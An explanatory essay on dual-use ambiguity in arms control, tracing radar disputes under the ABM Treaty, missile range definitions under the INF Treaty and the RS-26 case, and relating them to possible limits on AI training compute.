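# Dual-use ambiguity in arms control disputes and in future AI agreements

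## Dual-use technology and the lines that treaties draw

Dual-use technology has both a permitted use, often civilian or defensive, and a restricted one. For example, a plant could use a fermenter, a tank in which microbes multiply under controlled conditions, to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. International law allows the vaccine and forbids the weapon. Someone studying a satellite photograph of the plant, or even an inspector standing next to the tank, may be unable to tell which one the owner is making.

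Dual-use ambiguity arises when the available evidence fits both a permitted activity and a forbidden one. The owner usually knows what the equipment is for, so the ambiguity depends on who is looking and how closely. One laboratory sample may settle a doubt that years of photographs could not. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, cites Gregory Koblentz, who wrote a book on biological weapons, for the point that a country can hide weapons work in institutes that appear to do ordinary medical research, or really do it. An honest government with the same institutes cannot easily prove its innocence.

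Arms control, the negotiation of limits on the possession or use of weapons, constantly runs into this problem because most weapons are related to some peaceful technology. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production, and Allied inspectors had to separate general machinery from machinery for making war material. As Vaynman and Volpe recount, many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods, and the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under the guise of railway development. Proposals to limit the training of AI systems have the same problem. No agreement limiting AI training appears to be in force as of October 2026, so for now most of the evidence has to come from past arms control.

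### Three kinds of ambiguity

Past disputes fall into roughly three kinds, and it helps to keep them apart because different evidence resolves each.

Some dual-use disputes concern one object with two functions. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. A large radar that gives warning of a missile attack might also help to shoot the missiles down. The two sides often agree about what the object is, and can even measure it, but disagree about what it is for or what it could do in a crisis. Sharper photographs help only a little, and an observer can usually learn more from the object's location, orientation and nearby equipment.

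Other disputes concern activities close to a numerical limit. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A missile that flies 480 kilometres in a test falls below the banned range, but it might fly 520 with a lighter load. A cap on the explosive yield of underground nuclear tests creates a similar problem, because foreign seismologists estimate the yield from tremors, and their margin of error may fall on both sides of the cap. These disputes are about measurement and need not involve disagreement about purpose, so better instruments or agreed measuring rules can narrow them.

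The remaining kind is an activity judged by its purpose. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states may not develop or keep biological agents if their kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This is a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans things by their purpose instead of listing them. The ban therefore covers agents that nobody had discovered when it was drafted, but it draws no visible line, because the same culture is lawful for testing a vaccine and unlawful for filling a bomb. Quantity is a clue, since a vaccine laboratory rarely needs tonnes, but legality depends on what someone intends to do with the agent.

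A real case can involve more than one kind of ambiguity. A fermenter, for example, has two functions, and its legality also depends on the purpose it is used for.

### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* describes dual use with two scales, whereas scholars used to treat it as a yes-or-no property. The yes-or-no label groups armoured vehicles with nuclear technology, although states have controlled the two in very different ways.

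Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes. The first is physical characteristics. A battleship has large guns and heavy armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a dangerous microbe is microscopic whatever its owner intends to use it for. The second is the development pathway, meaning whether military and civilian versions need different equipment and production methods. The third is deployment patterns. For example, ski areas and road agencies fire army guns to bring down avalanches, but a single gun at a fixed mountain post looks nothing like a mobile battery with its ammunition vehicles. The fourth is conversion speed, since a slow conversion gives other states more time to notice.

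The researcher weighs these attributes without a formula and gives the technology a high or low score. Nuclear technology does badly on all four. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs, the civilian and military pathways overlap until the final stage of making a weapon, and conversion gets faster as a state accumulates material. A 1963 US intelligence estimate described the early part of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

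Low distinguishability produces a detection constraint, meaning that states need more information to be confident that nobody is cheating. They must get it from better intelligence, which is costly and imperfect, or from inspectors on the ground. How much harm those inspectors might do depends on the other scale.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the military and the economy, which affects how much an inspection would reveal. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since cheaper technologies spread more widely. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately. They rate nuclear technology low on both, artillery high on the military side and low on the civilian side, and chemical weapons low on the military side and high on the civilian side, because so much of the economy uses the wider chemical industry's products.

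High integration produces a disclosure constraint, because inspections can reveal information that a state needs to protect even if it is complying. Suppose a treaty banned armed drones and inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to check that it made none. They might learn trade secrets and the weak points of other military drones that share the factory's components. They would see how many drones the country could build in a war, which would help an enemy choose targets. Widely used equipment also tends to be kept near other equipment, so inspecting it at a base exposes the other equipment too. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments worry most about their forces and only slightly less about their economies.

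Combining the two scales gives four cases. The counts in the table come from adding up the grades in the study's summary of results.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Expected result | Episodes, with the support found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles from the technology itself | 2: both strong |
| Low | Low | Violations hard to detect, but states can tolerate intrusive inspections of a narrow subject | 6: 4 strong, 2 neutral |
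| High | High | Violations easy to spot, so states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections | 16: 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Low | High | A "dead zone", where states need inspections and cannot afford them | 5: 4 strong, 1 moderate |

The data set covers every technology that, by the authors' rules, states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, from firearms to cyber weapons. It includes 24 technologies, five of which changed enough over time to count twice, for a total of 29 episodes. The authors also checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They graded 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral, and none as evidence against it.

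The rocket case is the strongest evidence, because the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but a 1962 intelligence estimate had concluded that the space and missile programmes used "the same boosters and launching facilities". The United States therefore asked to inspect both kinds of site, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space launchers had grown larger, still burned liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites, while long-range missiles had moved into hardened silos. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

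Vaynman and Volpe cite a declassified 1971 estimate against the rival explanation that satellites had simply improved. Its analysts told the two programmes apart by differences in the rockets and launch sites, not by sharper pictures. This is good evidence, but cameras and rockets were changing in the same years, and one case can't fully separate their effects.

Military and civilian space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart after space stations and reusable craft arrived. In the 1960s American analysts were confident they could spot an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions. During later talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, and then struggled to find any way to let the Soviets check that the Shuttle was harmless. Three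 rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement, in part because inspections would have exposed too much.

The theory is weakest on mixed cases. Chemical and biological technology (after 1953) have identical scores: low distinguishability, low military integration, high civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe place chemistry among the cases where inspections are bearable and biology in the dead zone. They argue that the chemical industry was mature and already heavily regulated by the 1990s, so governments could persuade it to accept the intrusive inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas biotechnology firms had new discoveries to protect and fought inspections. This history is plausible, but it means that the placement rests partly on how the negotiations went, which the theory is supposed to explain. Biology earned only a "moderate" grade because states signed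 the Biological Weapons Convention, without verification, where the theory predicts almost no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that Washington had already decided to end its own programme and thought Moscow would gain little by cheating, but the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale.

The paper makes the limited claim that technology constrains agreements without deciding them. It holds all else equal and accepts that the balance of power, domestic politics and relations between rivals also matter. It tries to explain which workable agreements are open to negotiators, not whether anyone signs one.

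The data set leaves out components and means of production because these are not themselves weapons, and this omission matters for AI. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give semiconductors and high-performance computers a quick score of low distinguishability and high integration. They kept such items out of the test because nobody had seriously tried to limit them, and counting them as failures would have biased the test in the theory's favour. Their conclusion nonetheless places military AI in the dead zone and suggests that states might do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities, though they could then respond only after the damage. That forecast concerns telling military AI systems from civilian ones. A limit on very large training runs raises a somewhat different question, which their cases do not test.

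### How treaties handle doubt

Treaty drafters expect doubts to arise and have a fairly standard set of tools for dealing with them. Many appear in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side monitored the other by national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or use deliberate concealment against it. The physicists Garwin and Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent for openly accepting such monitoring. Where monitoring from outside is not enough, other treaties add inspections. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for instance, states without nuclear weapons may produce nuclear material, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency can verify its peaceful use.

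The parties also need a forum for disputes. The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body where either government could raise questions about the other's conduct. According to a history of the treaty reposted by Russian Life (2008), the United States used the commission to raise complaints under the first round of US–Soviet strategic arms agreements, and in each case either the Soviet activity stopped or further information eased the American concern. When a dispute is about wording, the parties can settle the meaning of a provision in an agreed statement. The ABM parties did so at the outset, recording for example that their limits also ruled out interceptors carrying more than one independently guided warhead.

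If talks fail, a party can allege a material breach. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for treaties, defines this as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a breach of a rule that the treaty needs in order to achieve its aim. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one lets the other end or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement, though a specially affected state may suspend it towards the violator. Any other party may also suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, a condition that seems to fit many disarmament treaties. The accuser must give notice with reasons and normally allow at least three months for objections. Under Article 45, a state that knows the facts and carries on as if nothing were wrong can lose the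 right to invoke the breach. This gives governments some reason to complain early, perhaps before they have good evidence.

A state that alleges a treaty breach has to argue about what the other side did, which is hard when the evidence is ambiguous. A withdrawal clause lets it leave without making that argument. According to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it considered that the treaty "jeopardized its supreme interests". President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* the US withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

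### Terms for AI compute

Limits on AI would need to apply to something measurable. Most proposals use compute, the computing work that AI chips do, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A figure such as 10^24 FLOP measures an amount of computation, not a speed. A chip performing 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 32 years to do that much computation, and a thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

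Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. Pre-training does this first, on very large amounts of data, and post-training refines the result. Most proposals seek to limit frontier training, which is training at or near the largest scale of the day.

Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. It does not change the model's weights, but it can use the same chips that trained the model.

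A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a ban or a duty to notify other governments. With a threshold, the parties do not have to agree on how dangerous a given model is. But they face the difficulties of any numerical limit, and they must be able to tell training from inference before they can measure training compute.

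## Radars under the ABM Treaty: early warning, space tracking or missile defence

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences partly by limiting radars. The missile defences of the 1970s needed large radars to find incoming warheads and guide interceptors to them. These radars took years to build, so if one superpower had started on a nationwide defence, the other would probably have noticed the radars long before the defence could work. But the same kind of radar can also warn of an attack or track satellites, and both governments wanted to keep those abilities, so the negotiators could not simply ban large radars.

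### How one radar can do three jobs

Older radars turn a dish to point the beam. A phased-array radar has a flat face of many small fixed antennas, and a computer steers the beam by slightly shifting the timing of the signal at each one. The beam can jump across the sky in milliseconds, so the radar can follow many objects at once. Operators can use it to spot missiles rising over the horizon and estimate their number, to measure the orbits of satellites, or to manage an ABM battle by picking out warheads and guiding interceptors to them.

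A radar's range depends largely on its power-aperture product, which is the mean power it emits multiplied by the area of its antenna. If the radar must search a fixed patch of sky in a fixed time, its range grows with the fourth root of this product, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the product. A radar with a large product can detect small objects thousands of kilometres away. Early warning, space tracking and missile defence may all need that ability, so a large product is weak evidence of which one the owner intends.

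A radar's frequency is a better clue to its purpose. The width of its beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 150 megahertz the wavelength is 2 metres, so an antenna 80 metres wide makes a beam about 1.4 degrees across, or 50 kilometres wide at a distance of 2,000 kilometres. At ten times the frequency, an antenna of the same width would make a beam 5 kilometres wide. A radar can locate an object more precisely than its beam width, but a low frequency still gives poorer data for aiming an interceptor. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere also disrupt low-frequency radio waves more than high-frequency ones, an effect called blackout.

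A battle-management radar has to keep working through nuclear explosions, so it needs hardening, meaning a structure that resists blast, shielding against electromagnetic pulse, and preferably its own power supply. An early-warning radar has done most of its job once it has reported the attack, so its owner can build it more cheaply.

Siting and orientation also matter, because a radar on the border that faces outward sees almost nothing above its own country and is poorly suited to guiding interceptors that defend the interior. It is also easy to attack, and a government would be rash to rely on it for nationwide defence.

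### The treaty's rules

The United States had worried about this overlap before the treaty existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) includes an American statement of July 1970 about the Soviet Union's Hen House early-warning radars. The American delegation said that these radars had "a significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances, and that it would object if the Soviet Union put more anti-aircraft missiles around them. The Soviet Union did not agree to this unilateral statement.

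In Article VI(b) of the treaty, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each party promises not to deploy early-warning radars "in the future" except at places "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The words "in the future" exempted radars that already existed in 1972.

In Agreed Statement F, the parties also agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a "potential" (the power-aperture product, in watts times square metres) above three million. Agreed Statement B assigned the same value to the smaller of the two large ABM radars that each side could build to defend a field of missile silos. Any phased-array radar above the limit therefore had a higher potential than a radar the parties had already recognised as part of a missile defence.

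The limit of three million watt-square metres is low for a radar of this kind. The transmitting antenna of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk measured 30 by 40 metres, or 1,200 square metres, so the radar would have reached the limit at a mean power of 2.5 kilowatts, about what an electric kettle draws. At a mean power of one megawatt, a round figure chosen for illustration, its potential would have been 1.2 billion, or 400 times the limit. The radar also had a separate, larger receiving antenna. Agreed Statement F does not specify which antenna to count, but at one megawatt the radar would have far exceeded the limit with either.

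Agreed Statement F, however, allowed a radar above the limit at a permitted ABM site or test range, or if it was an early-warning radar that obeyed Article VI(b). Such a radar was also lawful if it was meant to track objects in space or to serve as a national technical means of verification, and the parties set no rule about location or orientation for these purposes. A government could therefore prove that a rival's radar exceeded the limit of three million many times over and still not know whether it was legal. For a large radar deep inside a country, legality depended on whether its owner meant it to watch satellites or missiles, and neither the treaty nor its agreed statements contained a test for telling these purposes apart.

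### Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a large phased-array radar under construction at Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. The radar was about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced north-east, across a wide stretch of Siberia. *Soviet Radar Site*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that US analysts thought work had been under way for several years. It also reported that the radar was near important Soviet missile bases and that Americans feared it could become the "battle manager" of a nationwide defence.

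The United States raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn, and Soviet officials replied that it was for tracking objects in space. According to a speech in the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1987), if the radar tracked satellites, the treaty did not constrain it and the Soviet Union could put it anywhere. By March 1987 President Reagan had reported the radar to Congress six times as a violation, and Soviet officials had denied the charge in public and in private.

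Some outside observers at first doubted that the dispute could be settled. In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists described it as "a question of the interpretation of intent". This was a fair description of the legal issue, but photographs showed a good deal about the radar's design, which could be compared with that of other Soviet radars.

The Soviet Union was building or operating eight early-warning radars similar in design to Krasnoyarsk, which the West called the Pechora class. Like them, Krasnoyarsk had separate buildings for its transmitter and receiver, set at an angle that suited objects coming over the horizon. It also faced the direction where an early-warning network most needed coverage. The title of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) refers to closing the final gap in coverage. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a Washington Times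 article by Gertz, described a secret US report that also found the radar filled "the last remaining gap" in Soviet warning against missiles.

According to Gertz, the secret report also found that the radar could not track space launches, which the Soviets claimed was its purpose. This would go too far as a claim about satellites in general, since a radar that can follow a warhead can follow a satellite that crosses its beam. The stronger argument was that a government wanting to track satellites had no convincing reason to build this design at this place, facing this way, whereas a government with a gap in its early-warning network had an obvious one. Each clue alone fitted the Soviet explanation well enough, but they were unlikely to all occur together by accident.

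In April 1987 Jane's Defence Weekly published an image of the radar from a Swedish commercial satellite company, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that it appeared to confirm the American charge. The image added little, because it let the public check only where the radar stood, which the Soviet government had never really disputed.

#### The visit of September 1987

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress and their experts tour the secret site. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Give 3 U.S. Lawmakers a Tour of Controversial Radar Site*, the Soviet news agency Tass called the visit "concrete confirmation" that Moscow intended to keep to the treaty. During their four hours there, the visitors found shoddy construction, no hardening against blast or electromagnetic pulse, windows on most floors, and dependence on outside power. The buildings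 were shells, years from operation.

These are poor qualities in a radar meant to direct a nuclear battle. Its reported frequency of roughly 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of what modern battle-management radars used, was further evidence against that role. The CIA reportedly judged it badly designed for missile defence. Anthony Battista, a technical expert with the delegation, thought that if it had been switched on that day, it would have been an early-warning radar, though a poor one.

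The delegation then announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). The qualification mattered because the treaty restricts deployment, and an empty building is arguably not yet a deployed radar. But the negotiators limited these radars because they take a long time to build, so the treaty makes little sense if a party may finish everything except the last installation of equipment. The Reagan administration continued to call Krasnoyarsk a clear violation.

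The visit gave good evidence against the most alarming interpretation of the radar, that it was the centre of a coming nationwide defence. But it did not help the Soviet legal position. Article VI(b) restricted early-warning radars, so stronger evidence that Krasnoyarsk was one made the violation clearer. Only the space-tracking explanation could have made the radar lawful, and the tour did not support it.

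#### The admission

Soviet officials had already admitted this among themselves. In a note dated 24 December 1986, one of them, Vitaly Katayev, wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) because its antenna faced into the country to cover the missile threat from the north-east. He added that his government had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for monitoring space, and that the Americans disputed this.

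The Soviet government publicly sought concessions in return for giving up the radar. In October 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States abandoned its own new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted construction unconditionally in October 1987, but in July 1988 Soviet negotiators offered to dismantle the equipment if Washington accepted the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which was stricter about testing new kinds of missile defence than the Reagan administration's preferred reading.

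The Americans refused any link. The five-yearly treaty review in August 1988 ended in discord, and the US delegation called the radar a "significant violation of a central element" of the treaty in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988). According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the delegation's leader, William Burns, had told Washington during the talks that the review could not end satisfactorily without a firm commitment to take the radar down. Gorbachev then proposed turning the site into an international space research centre, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, repeated the idea in talks recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Shevardnadze also kept open an older offer to dismantle the radar if both sides agreed not to leave the treaty for a set period. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times'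 *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the quarrel had become a matter of "face", with Washington insisting on an admission that Moscow refused to make.

The Soviet government gave way in September 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* (1989), Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament in October that the station was "an open violation of ABM". The article also quotes him as saying "Finally, we understood that the installation had been built at the wrong place", which Katayev had understood almost three years earlier.

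The Soviet Union seems to have built the Krasnoyarsk radar where it did to save money. Covering the same gap in early warning lawfully would have taken one or perhaps two radars in the far north-east of Siberia, a long way from the main transport routes. Saving on construction is a much less frightening motive than preparing a nationwide missile defence, but it did not excuse breaking a major arms control agreement. Outsiders who assumed that only a military plan could justify the risk of being caught would have misread this case.

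### Pechora, the lawful twin

The Pechora class is named after a radar near the town of Pechora in northern Russia, which began operating in 1984. It has the same general design as the Krasnoyarsk radar, and its potential is also far above three million watt-square metres. Nobody made a serious case that it was illegal, because it faces outward, towards the Arctic.

Pechora's coordinates put it more than 300 kilometres inland, and the treaty does not specify how far inland the periphery extends. The two governments could have argued about this for years, but in 1990 the administration of President George H. W. Bush accepted that every radar of the class except Krasnoyarsk was on the periphery and oriented outward. The vagueness of "periphery" did little harm because Krasnoyarsk was so different from the other radars. It would have been a bigger problem if the Soviet Union had built that radar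 450 kilometres inland, facing a border.

The same 1990 report also warned that the eight lawful radars, though apparently consistent with the treaty, could be the slow-to-build part of a nationwide defence. But these radars shared Krasnoyarsk's low frequency and probably its soft construction, and they covered very little of the Soviet interior. The siting rule let both sides have early warning while making the radars much less useful for missile defence, as the negotiators wanted, and a satellite photograph was enough to check compliance.

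### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet counter-charge was about American radars whose purpose was never in dispute. When the parties signed the treaty in 1972, the United States already had early-warning radars at Thule and Fylingdales, with fixed parabolic antennas and rotating dishes. In July 1983 the US Air Force hired Raytheon to put a large phased-array radar at Thule. It had two faces covering 240 degrees and began operating in 1987. In 1989 Raytheon started on a three-faced radar at Fylingdales, covering 360 degrees.

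Soviet officials raised the two sites privately soon after the Americans raised Krasnoyarsk, and publicly in 1985. The complaint was probably partly a debating tactic, as its timing suggested. But the contract for Thule also dated from that summer, and the argument has to be judged on the treaty's text.

The Soviet Union argued that these were new early-warning radars, deployed after 1972 at sites not on the periphery of American territory. The US government answered that the sites were lawful because they predated the treaty, and that it was only modernising them. It could point to a secret understanding from the Standing Consultative Commission that reportedly allowed a party to modernise an ABM radar by building a new one in its place.

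The American position is somewhat reasonable. Accurate warning makes a mistaken nuclear launch less likely, which is good for both countries, and a radar in Greenland or Yorkshire is badly placed to guide interceptors defending the United States. The treaty does not explicitly ban modernising early-warning radars.

The treaty's text gives the modernisation argument less support. Article VII, the modernisation clause, covers "ABM systems or their components" and doesn't mention early-warning radars. Even if it were read to include them, it is "subject to the provisions of this Treaty", so it would not override Article VI(b). Agreed Statement F also sets a limit on phased-array radars that did not apply to the old dishes, so replacing the dishes with phased arrays moved the sites from a loosely regulated category into a strictly regulated one. Similarly, the treaty allowed a party to modernise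 an ABM radar, but not to replace a fixed one with a mobile one.

*U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, made this point with an old joke about a family axe that has had two new handles and a new head. It argued that replacing the radars was more like turning the axe into a chainsaw, when chainsaws are illegal. The article also wrongly claimed that the old and new radars at Fylingdales would be miles apart, which would have defeated the argument that the work there was modernisation. The new building went up close to the old ones.

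In The Christian Science Monitor's *Updating radars violates treaty. Analyst says US is 'nibbling' at ABM treaty* (1986), an analyst named Schwartz pointed out that Greenland is not the edge of US territory, which is hard to answer. His other argument, that the radars broke the ban on placing ABM components abroad, was weaker because it treats an early-warning radar as an ABM component, whereas Article VI deals with early-warning radars separately from ABM radars. If Schwartz were right about components, the legality of Pechora would be in doubt too.

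American experts were divided. Gerard Smith, who led the US negotiators in 1972, thought the new radars probably violated the treaty, as did his legal adviser John Rhinelander and the delegation's executive secretary, Raymond Garthoff. In 1987 Rhinelander rated Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70 on a scale where 100 was the clearest possible violation. Sidney Graybeal, another member of the delegation and later the first US representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, defended both radars. The Air Force had told Congress in 1980 that it had decided against phased arrays at the two sites, partly because they might conflict with the treaty. That statement weakens the claim that the treaty had always allowed them.

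On balance, the Soviet reading fits the treaty's words better, though the American reading has a reasonable claim to fit its purpose. Both radars were plainly for early warning, and neither side disputed their location, type or approximate date, so more evidence would not have resolved the disagreement. Even so, the United States agreed in February 1990 to let Soviet experts visit. A visit could reassure them that the radars were not part of a missile defence, but it could not settle whether replacing a dish with a phased array counts as deploying a radar "in the future". The parties could have settled that with an agreed statement, which they already had a commission to negotiate.

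The two sides did not write a common rule, perhaps because each preferred its own accusation. American officials would have had to admit that their case at Thule was doubtful while demanding the destruction of the Krasnoyarsk radar. Shevardnadze confessed to the Soviet violation in a speech, and claimed in the same speech that the confession gave Moscow "the legal and moral right to insist on a clear answer" about the stations in Greenland and England. Thule was also disputed in Denmark, which is responsible for Greenland's defence. *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland* (Fischer, 1993) describes the radar as a major issue in Danish security debate in early 1987.

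### Space tracking again, at Vardø

The space-tracking exception led to another dispute while the treaty was in force, this time with Russia accusing the United States. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty* reported Russian complaints about a radar at Vardø, in the far north of Norway. American and Norwegian officials insisted that it only tracked space debris. A Russian general found this "especially outrageous" after the American campaign against Krasnoyarsk, and Leonid Ivashov, who ran the Russian defence ministry's international department, was confident that the radar's main purpose was missile defence.

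The comparison is legally fair, since the United States was now relying on the explanation it had rejected in the 1980s, but it doesn't show that the explanation was false at Vardø. The case against Krasnoyarsk was based on radars of the same type whose purpose was known, a gap in a warning network, and finally an admission. The Russian officials offered no comparable evidence in public, and Ivashov said that his department had no plans to ask Norway for an inspection.

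## Missiles tested near the range limits of the INF Treaty

The disputes over radars were mostly about purpose, whereas the INF Treaty relied mainly on range. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried, but not missiles on ships or aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the treaty, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, the text of a November 2018 press briefing.

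Foreign radars and satellites can track a missile's test flight, which makes a range limit look easier to check than a purpose. But a missile has no single range, and a test shows only how far it flew that day with that load. The negotiators therefore had to choose which range counted, and they used different rules for ballistic and cruise missiles.

### Two definitions of range

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts along an arc. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that flies on wings, under engine power, until it reaches its target.

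For missile types that the treaty does not list by name, Article VII(4) defines a ballistic missile's range as "the maximum range to which it has been tested" (Reagan Library, 1987). It defines a cruise missile's range as the distance, measured along the Earth's surface, that the missile can fly in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel. Under Article VII(2), if one missile of a type falls in the banned range, so does every other missile of that type.

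The ballistic rule was easy to apply because both governments could watch the tests and note the longest flight. But it counted only tested range, so a ballistic missile that stayed below 500 kilometres in every test was lawful even if it could have flown past the limit with a lighter warhead. A single flight beyond 5,500 kilometres put a missile outside the treaty.

The cruise missile rule avoids this weakness by counting distance the missile may never have flown in a test. This makes sense because a cruise missile can fly in circles or land with fuel left, so observers learn little about its range from one flight. But to apply the rule, an outsider has to know the size of the fuel tank and how fast the engine burns fuel, and neither is visible in a satellite photograph.

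### Payload, fuel and flight profile

A ballistic missile's range depends mostly on its speed when the engines stop. Each stage adds speed equal to its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the missile's mass with that stage's fuel to its mass without it. The payload is part of both masses, so a heavier payload lowers the ratio.

Suppose a missile's last stage holds 6 tonnes of fuel, weighs 0.7 tonnes empty and has an exhaust speed of 2.7 kilometres per second (round figures chosen for illustration). With a payload of 0.8 tonnes, the stage adds 2.7 × ln(7.5/1.5), or about 4.35 kilometres per second. With a payload of 1.2 tonnes, it adds 2.7 × ln(7.9/1.9), or about 3.85. If we ignore air resistance, a missile needs about 6.2 kilometres per second to fly 5,800 kilometres, and losing half a kilometre per second cuts the range to about 4,500. An extra 400 kilograms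 of payload can therefore take the same missile from above the treaty's upper limit to well inside the banned range.

A missile's range also depends on its flight path. At any given speed, one launch angle carries the missile farthest. A commander may prefer a lower, flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, because it gives the target less warning, but the missile then does not reach its maximum range.

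A cruise missile's range is roughly its speed multiplied by its flying time. A bigger warhead takes up space that could hold fuel. Flying low helps the missile hide from radar, but the engine burns more fuel per kilometre in the thicker air. The treaty's phrase "standard design mode" therefore leaves some room for argument about which height and speed are standard.

### The RS-26 and the upper limit

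The RS-26, also called Rubezh, is a solid-fuelled Russian missile that the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology began developing in 2008. Russia presented it as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. The INF Treaty did not cover ICBMs, but New START, a 2010 US–Russian treaty, limited their numbers.

The RS-26's first launch failed in September 2011. In May 2012 it flew from Plesetsk in northern Russia to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east. The missile database of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in its entry *RS-26 Rubezh*, gives the distance as 5,800 kilometres, with one light warhead. Rehbein and Swegle (2025), in *Russia’s November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro*, give 5,700. Both figures are within 6 per cent of the limit. Rehbein and Swegle list four more successful flights between October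 2012 and March 2015. Each covered only about 2,000 kilometres, from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia to Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The October 2012 flight carried a heavier payload, according to CSIS, and the December 2013 flight carried several warheads, according to Rehbein and Swegle.

The legal case for the RS-26 is quite strong. Under Article VII(4), a missile's range is the maximum it has flown, so shorter flights don't bring it back under 5,500 kilometres once it has flown farther. A 2013 Carnegie Endowment article noted that countries have always tested ICBMs at shorter ranges too, so critics who condemned the RS-26 for its 2,000-kilometre flights could say the same of practically every ICBM.

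Russia had other reasons for using the inland range. Russian sources said the aim was to keep the tests away from the foreign intelligence ships that watch Kamchatka. Rehbein and Swegle think the flights probably involved a new way of releasing warheads, with a small rocket motor on each one. A government developing a genuine ICBM might also want to hide this method.

American critics thought the ICBM label was a trick. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* repeats an unnamed official's claim that Russia had a new intermediate-range missile and had "classified [it] as an ICBM because it would violate the INF treaty". This is a charge of circumvention, in which a state obeys the words of a treaty while acquiring what the treaty was supposed to prevent. By this account, Russia would have flown the missile once with almost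 no payload to earn the ICBM label, and then developed it with the payload it meant to use.

Rehbein and Swegle offer a better version of the criticism, asking whether the missile could still have reached 5,500 kilometres with several warheads, each with its own motor. As they write, "one payload's ICBM may be different payload's IRBM" (intermediate-range ballistic missile). They also note that a contract for its transport vehicle implied that the missile weighed about 32 tonnes, while the Yars, the Russian ICBM from which it was supposedly derived, weighs almost 50. Russian reports named bases near Irkutsk, from which the missile could have reached all of China.

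The evidence suggests that the RS-26 barely had intercontinental range and that Russia wanted it mainly for regional targets. That does not make it unlawful, since the INF Treaty had no rule about the payload on the test flight that qualified a missile as an ICBM. Classifying the RS-26 as an ICBM also meant that each one deployed would have counted against Russia's New START limits. Russia already had many ICBMs that could hit Europe or China.

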